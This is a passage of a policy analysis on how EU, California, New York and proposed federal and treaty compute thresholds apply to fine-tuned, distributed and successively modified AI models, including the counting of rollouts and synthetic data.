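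The guidelines contain no such experiment to support the one-third rule. Compute alone would probably be a poor predictor of the results of reinforcement learning, because Khatri and colleagues found that different training recipes led to clearly different performance ceilings on the same model.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also doubt that developers will soon be able to predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behavior. If they are right, a developer who releases a model cannot reliably use a worst-case test like OpenAI's to guarantee how it will behave after further training. Testing each modified version would make that prediction unnecessary. A regulator could run the tests itself if the weights are open, but it would have to choose which of the many modified models to test.

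### Enforcement and pressure to raise the threshold

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand information and access to models, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests on August 24. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

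These powers do not solve the problem of checking compute figures. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their compute use. Modifiers are even harder to check than large providers, because a modifier works out for itself whether it has passed the one-third threshold and need not declare anything if it decides that it hasn't. The Commission also accepts two methods of calculation, and for Thomson's mid-training their results differed by a factor of twelve.

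The Commission does not appear to have revised the one-third rule. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the guidelines to April 28, 2026, in one place and to July 18, 2026, in another. But the contents it describes match the 2025 text, and the European Commission's website gives the publication date as July 18, 2025, so the firm probably got the year wrong. The Commission has also not requested technical standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, so the guidelines and the Code of Practice remain the main references.

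The 10²⁵ figure is more likely to change, because the Commission can adjust it without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that by April 2026 tens of models looked set to cross the threshold within months, but the Commission had not committed to updating it.

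Other critics object to relying on one number at all. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that one-dimensional compute thresholds depart from the technologically neutral approach lawmakers originally took in the Act. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) describes how distillation and reinforcement learning weaken the thresholds, and discusses qualitative criteria as an alternative. But in its plans for 2026, the Commission prioritized a review of the compute threshold and put off work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

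Raising only the compute threshold for systemic risk would reduce oversight of modified models. At a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, the law would no longer presume that Llama 3.1 405B has systemic risk. Someone who modified it using half its original training compute would pass the one-third limit and become a provider, but would not have to test the new model for dangerous capabilities unless the Commission designated it as having systemic risk.

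## California and New York: laws that start at 10^26 operations

The California and New York laws start at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a less strict successor to the vetoed SB 1047. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed a first version in December 2025, but in March 2026 the legislature passed a replacement that closely follows California's wording. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

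The figure goes back to Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which, as *Beyond Training* notes, imposed reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump later revoked the order, but both states' laws use the same figure. Neither state's legislative findings explain why lawmakers chose it. California's findings say the general aim was to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They add that these companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

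A federal export rule of January 2025, since rescinded, also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to control model weights. According to Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, the rule covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but not weights that anyone can download. On that description, it would not have covered a model that a group retrained from an open one and then published. If the group kept its version private, the model might not have been exempt, but the rule could have covered it only if the training had reached 10²⁶ operations.

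### One test for the model and another for the developer

Both state laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model. The wording is the same in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law, and in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

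Rollouts very probably count, perhaps even discarded ones, because the definition names reinforcement learning and generating answers is part of reinforcement learning. It is much less clear whether they count under the EU's narrower definition of training compute. Neither state law mentions judge models or synthetic data, or gives a formula for converting chip-hours into operations.

The definition also doesn't specify whose "original training run" it means. If Alibaba trains a model and an outsider retrains it, the total could include Alibaba's compute or only the outsider's. Including both is the better reading, since the words "the developer applies" describe only the later modifications. But an outsider may not know how much compute the original developer used, and neither law has a fallback figure like the EU's.

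Inherited compute matters less than it first appears because most duties fall on a "frontier developer", which has a separate test. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the threshold. Someone who downloads a model has not used the releaser's compute in any ordinary sense.

On the more natural reading, inherited compute can make a model a frontier model without making the person who modified it a frontier developer. One could argue that the original run also counts as compute the person has used, since the threshold's technical specifications include it in the model's total. But then almost anyone who had trained a frontier model would meet the condition automatically, and the words about what the person has used would add very little.

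For example, suppose an outsider adds 7×10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning to Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8×10²⁵ to train. The total is 1.08×10²⁶, so the result is a frontier model. But neither Meta nor the outsider used 10²⁶ alone, so neither is a frontier developer of it. If Meta had done both stages, it would be one. The EU has a similar gap for modifiers who stay below a third of the original compute, but this one is much wider, because an outsider could use almost 10²⁶ FLOP on any starting model without becoming a frontier developer.

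### The distance to 10²⁶

Few outsiders will come near that amount. The next table shows how much reinforcement learning it would take to bring several starting models to a total of 10²⁶ FLOP. The costs assume chips that rent for $2 an hour and run at 5% of their peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Starting model | Original compute (FLOP) | Reinforcement learning needed (FLOP) | Multiple of original | Cost |
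|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3×10²⁴ | 9.7×10²⁵ | 29 | $1.1 billion |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.5×10²⁴ | 9.7×10²⁵ | 28 | $1.1 billion |
| Qwen3.5-397B (estimate) | 3.7×10²⁴ | 9.6×10²⁵ | 26 | $1.1 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10²⁵ | 6.2×10²⁵ | 1.6 | $0.7 billion |

For DeepSeek-V3, this is about 4,800 times the 2.0×10²² FLOP that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning probably took. It would take 100,000 chips more than seven months. Running the chips at 30% of peak would cut the cost to about $180 million, which is still far more than a volunteer project could afford.

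These multiples show how much compute would bring the model's total to 10²⁶ operations. To become a frontier developer, the outsider would have to use the whole 10²⁶ itself. That raises the multiple only slightly for V3, from 29 to 30 times its original compute, but considerably for Llama, from 1.6 to 2.6.

Thomson is an example of how far this kind of work falls below the state laws' threshold. Its total compute is about 4% of the threshold, even including Alibaba's estimated compute. Thomson Reuters' share is less than 0.5%, by the company's own generous count.

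### A small change to a very large model

The opposite case is a small modification of an open model whose training already exceeded 10²⁶ operations. None of the starting models in the table reached that level. The mixture-of-experts design that DeepSeek and Alibaba use also makes the threshold harder to reach. A model with V3's 37 billion active parameters would have to train on about 450 trillion tokens to reach it, 30 times as many as V3 did.

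Suppose a company releases a model trained with 2×10²⁶ FLOP, and a start-up adds 10²² FLOP of reinforcement learning. The new version is a frontier model if inherited compute counts. But the start-up itself has used only a ten-thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold, so it is not a frontier developer and has no obligations under either law, however much its training improved the model.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reaches the same result for companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models. The firm's list does not include retraining the weights, so whether the law covers someone who does that depends on the statutory definition alone.

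The outcome could change if a company such as OpenAI made the modification. Both laws require a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Neither explicitly requires the existing model to be the developer's own. A company that already qualifies as a frontier developer because of its other models could therefore have to publish a report for a modification that a start-up could release without one.

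### When many parties supply the compute

In a distributed run, the coordinator is the obvious candidate for frontier developer because it controls the training. A contributor who generates a small share of the rollouts has hardly "trained" the model. It is less clear whether the coordinator has "used" compute that ran on other people's machines.

The coordinator has probably used the contributors' computing power. A company that rents chips from a cloud provider plainly uses them, and the same seems true when the owner lends them for free. If a court disagreed, a run could pass 10²⁶ operations without making anyone a frontier developer. For instance, a coordinator might perform 3×10²⁵ operations on its own cluster while a thousand contributors together performed another 9×10²⁵.

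New York's law makes this argument harder to win. It defines a "person" to include joint ventures, associations and any "group of persons acting in concert", so the state could treat the coordinator and contributors as one developer and add up their compute. SB 53 uses the word "person" without defining it. Even in New York, it is unclear whether strangers who install the same software are acting in concert, or whether each would be responsible for the group's duties.

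RAISE covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. A few contributors in Brooklyn might bring a distributed run within its scope, wherever the coordinator is. An office within the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can make rules that could settle such questions.

The laws are more lenient about the weights a coordinator sends to contributors during training, because giving a third party access to a model mainly to develop it does not count as deployment. A coordinator would therefore owe a transparency report only when it released the finished model or offered it for use, not each time it sent out new weights.

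### Revenue and the heavier duties

All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report with each new model, including its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The company must also summarize its risk assessments in the transparency report, disclose how much outside evaluators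 were involved, and regularly send the state its assessments of risks from internal use of its models.

A volunteer project would nearly always fall outside this group. Borrowed machines are not revenue, and an affiliate is a company under common control, so lending chips would not by itself make a rich contributor's income count. If New York treated the project's members as one person, their revenues might count together, but the law has no rule for measuring them.

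The civil penalties also apply almost entirely to large developers. California can fine them up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A smaller developer that reached 10²⁶ operations and ignored its reporting duties would be breaking the law but would not face these fines. SB 53's whistleblower protections do bind smaller frontier developers, and employees can enforce them in court. But they cover employees responsible for safety risks, so unpaid contributors would probably not be protected.

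Revenue is a reasonable guide to which developers can afford the paperwork, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. A heavily funded laboratory could train a leading model before it has earned $500 million. Thomson Reuters, by contrast, has billions of dollars in revenue, so it would face the heavier duties as soon as its own compute passed 10²⁶ operations. Its modification used far too little compute to reach that threshold.

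RAISE exempts Empire AI, a research consortium. It also exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, so a university there could coordinate a run of any size as research without any obligations under the law. SB 53 has no such exemption.

### The distillation clause New York dropped

The first version of RAISE would have covered some cheaper models. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, that version counted a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as a frontier model only if the compute cost more than $100 million. It also counted a model distilled from a larger frontier model, meaning trained on that model or its answers to gain similar abilities, if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million.

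At Heim and Koessler's rate of $7 million per 10²⁵ FLOP, $5 million buys about 7×10²⁴ FLOP. At the $2 an hour and 5% utilization assumed above, it buys 4.5×10²³ FLOP. Either way, a distilled model could have qualified with a small fraction of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The original law would have affected few of the open models described so far. DeepSeek-R1, whose answers Nvidia and Prime Intellect used, was itself trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and Microsoft used little compute to train Phi-4-reasoning on o3-mini's answers. The law also defined a "large developer" as one that had spent over $100 million on compute in total, which would have excluded a small group even if its model qualified.

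The amended act no longer has a distillation clause. A distilled model is now a frontier model only if its own training uses more than 10²⁶ operations. The larger model's training compute doesn't count, because copying its behavior into a separate model does not modify it. The act treats continued training on downloaded weights more strictly, at least when classifying the model, although the two methods can have similar results. A regulator would have had trouble proving distillation from a model's weights alone, but the clause was the only part of either law meant to cover the transfer of abilities from a model trained with a lot of compute to one trained with little.

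The amendment also removed a rule about transfers. In the New York State Senate's text of the original bill, a person who received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model would have taken over the developer's duties if the seller kept none of those rights. The rule would not have applied to someone who only downloaded open weights, because the releaser normally keeps its rights.

### A federal bill based on spending

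Congress does not appear to have overridden either state law. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) calls for a national approach, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. On November 10, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) still listed RAISE as taking effect in January. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

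The most detailed proposal for doing so is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Their June draft proposed pre-empting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the July bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency, auditing and incident reporting about catastrophic risk, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

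The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for defining a frontier model, but makes the heavier duties depend mainly on spending.

| | SB 53 | RAISE as amended | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Heavier duties | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in 36 months |
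| Top tier | None | None | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending in 36 months |

The FRONTIER Act would require companies in its top tier to hire a licensed outside verifier. One supporter, quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says that tying coverage to research investment lets smaller innovators avoid red tape.

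Spending is a better measure than revenue for a laboratory that has raised a lot of money but sold little, although the bill still requires $50 million in revenue. It is no better for volunteer projects, because the bill counts amounts a developer has "paid or incurred", and free use of contributors' machines would add nothing to the coordinator's total. Even Thomson Reuters' whole $40 million programme comes to only 4% of the $1 billion.

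The bill might treat small modifications of very large models more strictly than the states do. Its definition of a frontier developer omits the words about compute a person "has used", and Trahan's summary applies the term to any entity that has trained a frontier model. If inherited compute counts, the start-up that added 10²² FLOP to a model above 10²⁶ could be a frontier developer under the bill. It would then have to publish a transparency report, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its work on the model if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

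The bill's rule on updates is a bigger problem for cheap improvements to smaller models. Regulators could raise the compute and spending thresholds but never lower them, even though the bill requires them to consider better algorithms, and algorithms that need less compute are a reason to lower a threshold. California's law is more flexible. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can check. Both are difficult when the threshold is a count of operations spread over many owners' machines.

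Other federal plans depend less on compute. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The Trump administration has also prepared a voluntary program for testing advanced models before release. As of August, the program exempted open-weight models, although officials told companies they were considering adding them, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

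## SYNTHETIC-2 and shared rollouts: whose compute is it?

INTELLECT-2's contributors generated rollouts for one model, which Prime Intellect updated on its own cluster. In July 2025 the company published a dataset of four million answers to mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems, which any developer can download and train on. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) describes how contributors' machines generated the answers. If ten developers train on the dataset, it isn't obvious which of them, if any, should add the contributors' compute to its own total.

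### Four million answers for anyone to use

Over three days, 1,253 chips joined the run. They included 392 H200s and 344 H100s in eight-chip machines, as well as many gaming cards. Contributors could connect their own machines. Prime Intellect said at the launch that they could also rent chips through the company and donate them.

Four models generated the answers. DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1, answered a smaller set of hard problems so developers could fine-tune other models on its reasoning. Two Qwen3 models and a small model distilled from R1-0528 attempted the problems that software can check, and their success rates indicate how hard each problem is. R1-0528 is too large for most machines, but Prime Intellect's software could split it into stages, with each machine running one stage and passing its intermediate results to the next.

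Prime Intellect checked contributors' work in two ways. TOPLOC, the method used for INTELLECT-2, tested whether contributors had run the assigned model, and typically took about a twenty-fifth as much work as generating the answers again. It produced 37 false alarms, or one for roughly every 108,000 answers, but Prime Intellect doesn't report how much cheating it caught. A separate check scored whether the answers were correct. The announcement calls all four million answers "verified", but the published data includes wrong ones, so "verified" presumably means that they passed TOPLOC.

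Prime Intellect does not report how many tokens the answers contain. At an average of 10,000 per answer, the total would be 40 billion. Generating them would have taken 3.0×10²¹ FLOP if R1-0528 (37 billion active parameters) had written every answer, or 3.2×10²⁰ FLOP if the smallest model (4 billion) had. The true figure is probably between these, at around 10²¹ FLOP.

The hardware formula gives a much higher estimate: the H100s and H200s would have performed 9.5×10²¹ FLOP if all of them had run for the full three days at 5% of peak. But some chips joined late, and machines that shared a model had to wait for one another, so this figure is closer to an upper bound.

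Even the ceiling is below the lowest EU threshold for modifiers, the fallback of 3.3×10²² FLOP, and 10²¹ FLOP is only 3% of that threshold. This dataset is unlikely to affect any developer's legal duties, but a later one a hundred times larger could.

### When ten developers train on the same answers

If ten developers each train a 32.5-billion-parameter model on all 40 billion tokens, each developer performs 7.8×10²¹ FLOP of updates, but the contributors performed their 10²¹ FLOP only once.

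Assigning the contributors' compute to Prime Intellect would not help a regulator assess the ten models, and Prime Intellect may never train on the data itself. Dividing the compute equally among the developers would make each one's total fall whenever someone else used the dataset. If all ten counted it in full, the combined figure would be 10²² FLOP for work that took 10²¹. But thresholds apply to one model at a time, and each model benefited from the whole dataset. The repeated counting would mislead only someone who added up the models' totals.

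Under Erben and colleagues' test, none of the ten would count the compute used to generate SYNTHETIC-2. The test counts compute that updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Reinforcement learning rollouts qualify because the model being trained generates them, and they are less useful to any other model. The answers in SYNTHETIC-2 do not qualify because any developer can reuse them, like a textbook.

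They use AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, as an example of why generation sometimes has to count. Generating each move took about 5.4×10¹³ operations and training on it took about 10¹¹, so counting only the training would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

The European Commission instead asks whether synthetic data is public. The table compares the two approaches, using the Commission's cumulative total.

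| Training material | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Private rollouts from the model in training | Counted | Counted |
| Published rollouts from the model in training | Counted | Probably exempt |
| Private answers from another model | Exempt | Counted |
| Published answers from another model | Exempt | Exempt |

### Publishing rollouts to lower the total

If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission expects the developer to count the compute for all 100. If the samples are publicly accessible, the developer does not have to count any of that compute. Whether rollouts are public can therefore determine whether a model exceeds the threshold.

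For example, a developer might start with a model that took 7×10²⁴ FLOP to train, generate rollouts with another 3×10²⁴, and use 1×10²⁴ for updates. If it keeps the rollouts private, the total is 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP and the presumption of systemic risk applies. Publishing them would lower the total to 8×10²⁴ and remove the presumption, although the model is identical. Few developers are near this scale yet. With a model of R1's size, the rollouts would come to about 40 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as V3's pretraining used.

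The table uses "probably" because a regulator could argue that generating rollouts contributes directly to parameter updates and therefore always counts. The annex doesn't settle this. It also doesn't specify when the data must become public, or whether a developer can publish only the samples it used and leave out the compute for the rest. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025) describes an earlier dataset that has no hidden discards, because the company published all two million answers, right and wrong, along with the 900,000 it had selected for fine-tuning.

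The Commission exempts public synthetic data because such data "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". This makes sense for a developer that collects web pages without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them, but much less for a coordinator that ordered the rollouts, received every file and then put them online. The Commission could limit the exemption to data that the developer neither generated nor commissioned. Publishing rollouts is useful because outsiders can inspect them, but it does not make the resulting model less capable.

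An earlier draft had no such exemption. In April 2025 the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed counting synthetic data even when a third party had generated it. Developers could use "reasonable estimates" if exact figures were impractical to obtain.

Microsoft wanted to drop the requirement altogether. In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, it argued that usually only part of a synthetic dataset ends up in the final training data, and that isolating the compute used to generate that part is "technically infeasible". Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the country's economy ministry in June 2025, according to *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the Lobbyregister, Germany's official register of lobbyists.

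The objection is strongest for data from many sources. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a dataset written by 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. A developer that buys a private dataset may also not know how many samples the seller discarded. But the objection is weak for rollouts in a developer's own training run. The coordinator knows the model's size and can count the tokens it receives, and if every sample counts, nobody needs to separate out the samples used for training. The final guidelines kept the requirement for private data, while the exemption for public data removed some of the hardest cases.

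The guidelines also give developers an incentive to call a useless batch of rollouts a failed experiment, because doing so can lower their compute total. Developers need not count failed synthetic-data experiments whose results they discard, but they must count discarded samples from a successful effort.

### Five ways to count one run

A distributed run's compute total can change severalfold depending on what is counted. Suppose 1,000 contributors each use a 32.5-billion-parameter model to generate 40,000 rollouts of 10,000 tokens, or 40 million rollouts in all. Of these, 5 million are lost when machines disconnect, and another 5 million fail the TOPLOC check or arrive too late. Because the problems are hard, every answer gets the same score in five-sixths of the remaining groups, and the trainer skips those groups. It updates the model on the last 5 million rollouts.

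| What counts | Rollouts counted | Generation (FLOP) | Total with updates (FLOP) | Share of the fallback limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rollouts generated | 40 million | 2.6×10²² | 3.6×10²² | 107% |
| Rollouts submitted | 35 million | 2.3×10²² | 3.3×10²² | 98% |
| Rollouts verified | 30 million | 2.0×10²² | 2.9×10²² | 88% |
| Rollouts trained on | 5 million | 3.3×10²¹ | 1.3×10²² | 39% |
| Parameter updates only | None | 0 | 9.8×10²¹ | 29% |

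The contributors' share of the counted compute ranges from zero to 73% across the five counts. The coordinator would exceed the fallback limit only if all generated rollouts were counted. Under the AI Office's April draft, it would have become a provider by any of the five counts, because the draft set a fixed limit of about 3×10²¹ FLOP for modifiers.

Counting **all rollouts generated** is closest to the Commission's treatment of private data, but the coordinator can't see work that never reaches it. Erben and colleagues point out that measuring compute by chip use works only on hardware under the developer's direct control. The coordinator would have to rely on contributors' reports, and some of Grail's contributors cheated when their rewards depended on how much they produced.

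The coordinator can estimate compute by counting the tokens in the submitted rollouts and multiplying by two operations per parameter. The estimate is slightly too high if some contributors secretly used a smaller model. It could be much too low if contributors score their own answers, as they did for INTELLECT-2, because the coordinator's software could then delete useless groups of rollouts before upload. This would cut the 35 million submitted rollouts to about 6 million without reducing the compute used. To prevent this undercount, a regulator could require the software to report how many rollouts it deletes.

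The number of **verified rollouts** is just as easy to measure, but it leaves out honest work that arrived late. "Verified" also needs a precise definition, because if it meant "correct", the count would exclude wrong answers, which GRPO also learns from.

Counting only the rollouts used for training gives an exact figure from the training log. But in this run it leaves out 88% of the generation, and it contradicts the Commission's example, which counts all 100 samples when only ten are used. A coordinator could also improve its model by generating many more rollouts and selecting more strictly, without raising the count.

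**Counting only parameter updates** is the easiest option to check, because all the counted work takes place on the coordinator's own cluster. But it leaves out everything the contributors do, so a coordinator could keep the count low by relying on generation as heavily as AlphaGo Zero did.

If the Commission's exemption applied, publishing the rollouts would reduce all the other counts to this one. Splitting the run among separate groups would lower each group's count under all five methods, unless the law required the parts to be added together.

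Adding the compute inherited with a model's weights to the compute behind its private data can count the same work twice. Suppose one group trains a model and keeps its rollouts, and a second group starts from the new weights and also trains on the stored rollouts. The second group's total would include the compute for those rollouts twice, once with the inherited weights and again as private data. For a similar problem with merged models, Erben and colleagues sensibly suggest counting the shared part once and adding only what is unique to each model. Training updates never cause this problem, since a second round of training on old data is new work.

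The best count is probably the submitted rollouts plus any that the software deletes before upload. The coordinator can measure both, and together they make up most of what the contributors did.

### Coordinators, contributors and publishers

Even an accurate compute count has no legal effect unless someone has to act on it. The European Commission addresses group projects only briefly. If a consortium has different people or organizations develop a model for it and places that model on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator, but may be the consortium itself, depending on the case. For a retrained model, the modification would also have to be large enough to create a new provider.

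The coordinator is the natural choice in a run like INTELLECT-2, because it keeps the records and can test the finished model. It also controls the weights, and the Commission names such control as an important factor in deciding who has modified a model.

Making the contributors jointly responsible would be much harder to justify. In the constructed run, each performs 2.6×10¹⁹ FLOP on average, less than 0.1% of the total, and none has any say in what the model learns. If all 1,000 were liable for safety tests they could not carry out, most people would stop lending machines. It can also be unclear who the contributor is. When someone rented chips for SYNTHETIC-2, one party paid for the computation and another owned the hardware. However, if a company supplied a third of the machines and helped choose the tasks, a regulator could reasonably treat it as a partner in the project.

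A contributor may also not know what the work is for. In SYNTHETIC-2, a machine that ran a middle stage of a divided model would have handled only intermediate numbers, with no readable question or answer. A contributor like this is not a provider under the AI Act, because it doesn't place the model on the market under its own name. Even Prime Intellect cannot know what every later developer will do with a public dataset. Contributors could still record whose software they ran and when, which would help an investigator find the coordinator without requiring contributors to judge the purpose of the work.

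The third candidate is whoever releases the final weights. This fits the Act's definition well, and a public release is easy to notice. If a developer uploads the weights to someone else's website, the Commission treats the developer, not the website, as the provider.

But people can upload weights anonymously, and a group that keeps its model private doesn't release anything. The Act also covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free, so hobbyists might argue that it does not apply to them. If the person who publishes the weights had no part in the training, they may know nothing about the compute used.

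### A run that nobody owns

Suppose anonymous developers write a blockchain program that assigns the problems, pays for rollouts and combines the updates by fixed rules. No company or association backs the program, and unlike Grail, the run has no central trainer.

The Act's definition of a provider includes any "other body", which might cover an informal group. That would help little in practice, because the Commission would have nobody to question and no assets from which to collect a fine. The next candidate for provider is the person who first publishes the weights, if anyone can identify that person.

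Otherwise, the duties could pass to a company that builds the model into a product. The Commission already treats a company as the model's provider if it puts a system containing the model on the EU market after the model's developer has clearly ruled out its use there. Extending this rule to models with no identifiable provider would cover commercial use but not private downloads.

### Successive runs by different groups

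Several groups can also train a model in turn, each starting from the weights the previous group published. Nobody coordinates the whole series, even though each run may have a coordinator. Because inherited compute counts toward the cumulative total, someone has to know how much compute the earlier groups used.

If each group repeated the constructed run on a model like Qwen 2.5 32B, together they would use a third of the original training compute after 33 runs if all generated rollouts count, or after about 120 if only updates count. By then some of the early groups might have disbanded, and later ones could not work out how many rollouts earlier groups had discarded. Each group could preserve this information by publishing a running total with its weights, listing updates and generation separately. The work would be trivial compared with the training, but the guidelines do not require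 it of modifiers who stay below the limits.

The AI Office's April draft proposed a rule that suited such a series. If the original compute and the modification together exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, the modifier would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk, as long as it knew or could reasonably be expected to know the original figure. The group whose run took the total over the threshold would have had to notify the Commission and test the model. The final guidelines omit this rule, so a modified model can now pass 10²⁵ FLOP without anyone clearly having to report it.

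Microsoft's *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* had also opposed this rule. It warned that a small company could take on all the duties for systemic risk after a minor change to a model just below the threshold, and that this might deter developers from making small safety improvements. The concern is fair, since the last group in a series may have done little of the work. The Commission could have addressed most of it by exempting modifications that used less than, say, 1% of the model's total compute, although a long series of very small runs would still have escaped the rule.

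## Proposed limits on post-training, clusters and measured capability

Under the EU's one-third rule, an outsider can add more compute to a large model than to a small one before any duties apply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a fixed cap on post-training, as part of a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people until developers know how to do so safely.

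### A fixed cap on post-training

The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. Post-training of existing models would have its own cap of 10²³ FLOP.

A limit on total training compute would not be enough, because popular open models already exceed it. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10²⁴ FLOP and gpt-oss-120b at 5×10²⁴. Counting this inherited compute would rule out any further training of these models, while excluding it would let an outsider add up to 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues reason that governments can't recall open weights but can still prevent large modifications to them.

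The next table applies the cap to earlier runs, assuming that the 10²² threshold for approval also covers post-training.

| Training on an existing model | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the cap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500-step example | 5.3×10²¹ | 5% | No approval needed |
| INTELLECT-2, middle estimate | 1.1×10²² | 11% | Approval and monitoring |
| R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, if done by an outsider | 2.0×10²² | 20% | Approval and monitoring |
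| Thomson-1.0-Large, lower estimate | 4×10²² | 40% | Approval and monitoring |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra's reinforcement learning | 1.5×10²³ | 150% | Banned |
| Thomson-1.0-Large, published total | 4.6×10²³ | 460% | Banned |

The cap is much stricter than the EU's rule, whose threshold is a third of the original model's training compute. That threshold is 11 times the cap for DeepSeek-V3 and about 130 times the cap for Llama 3.1 405B. But R1-Zero's large gain on AIME used only about a fifth of the compute the cap allows, so the approval requirement would probably matter more than the ban. The example run uses about a nineteenth of the cap and would need no approval unless inspectors also counted its extra passes and discarded rollouts, which would bring it to almost exactly 10²² FLOP. For Thomson, the run's legality would therefore depend on how inspectors calculated its compute.

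A fixed cap also gets weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 3.7×10²¹ FLOP, which wouldn't need approval, would achieve in three years what 10²³ FLOP achieves now. The treaty would therefore restrict research into better algorithms, and inspectors would check that approved runs used only permitted methods. Scher and colleagues call more efficient use of fine-tuning compute a major risk to the agreement, so this restriction could cover studies like Khatri and colleagues' search for a better reinforcement learning recipe.

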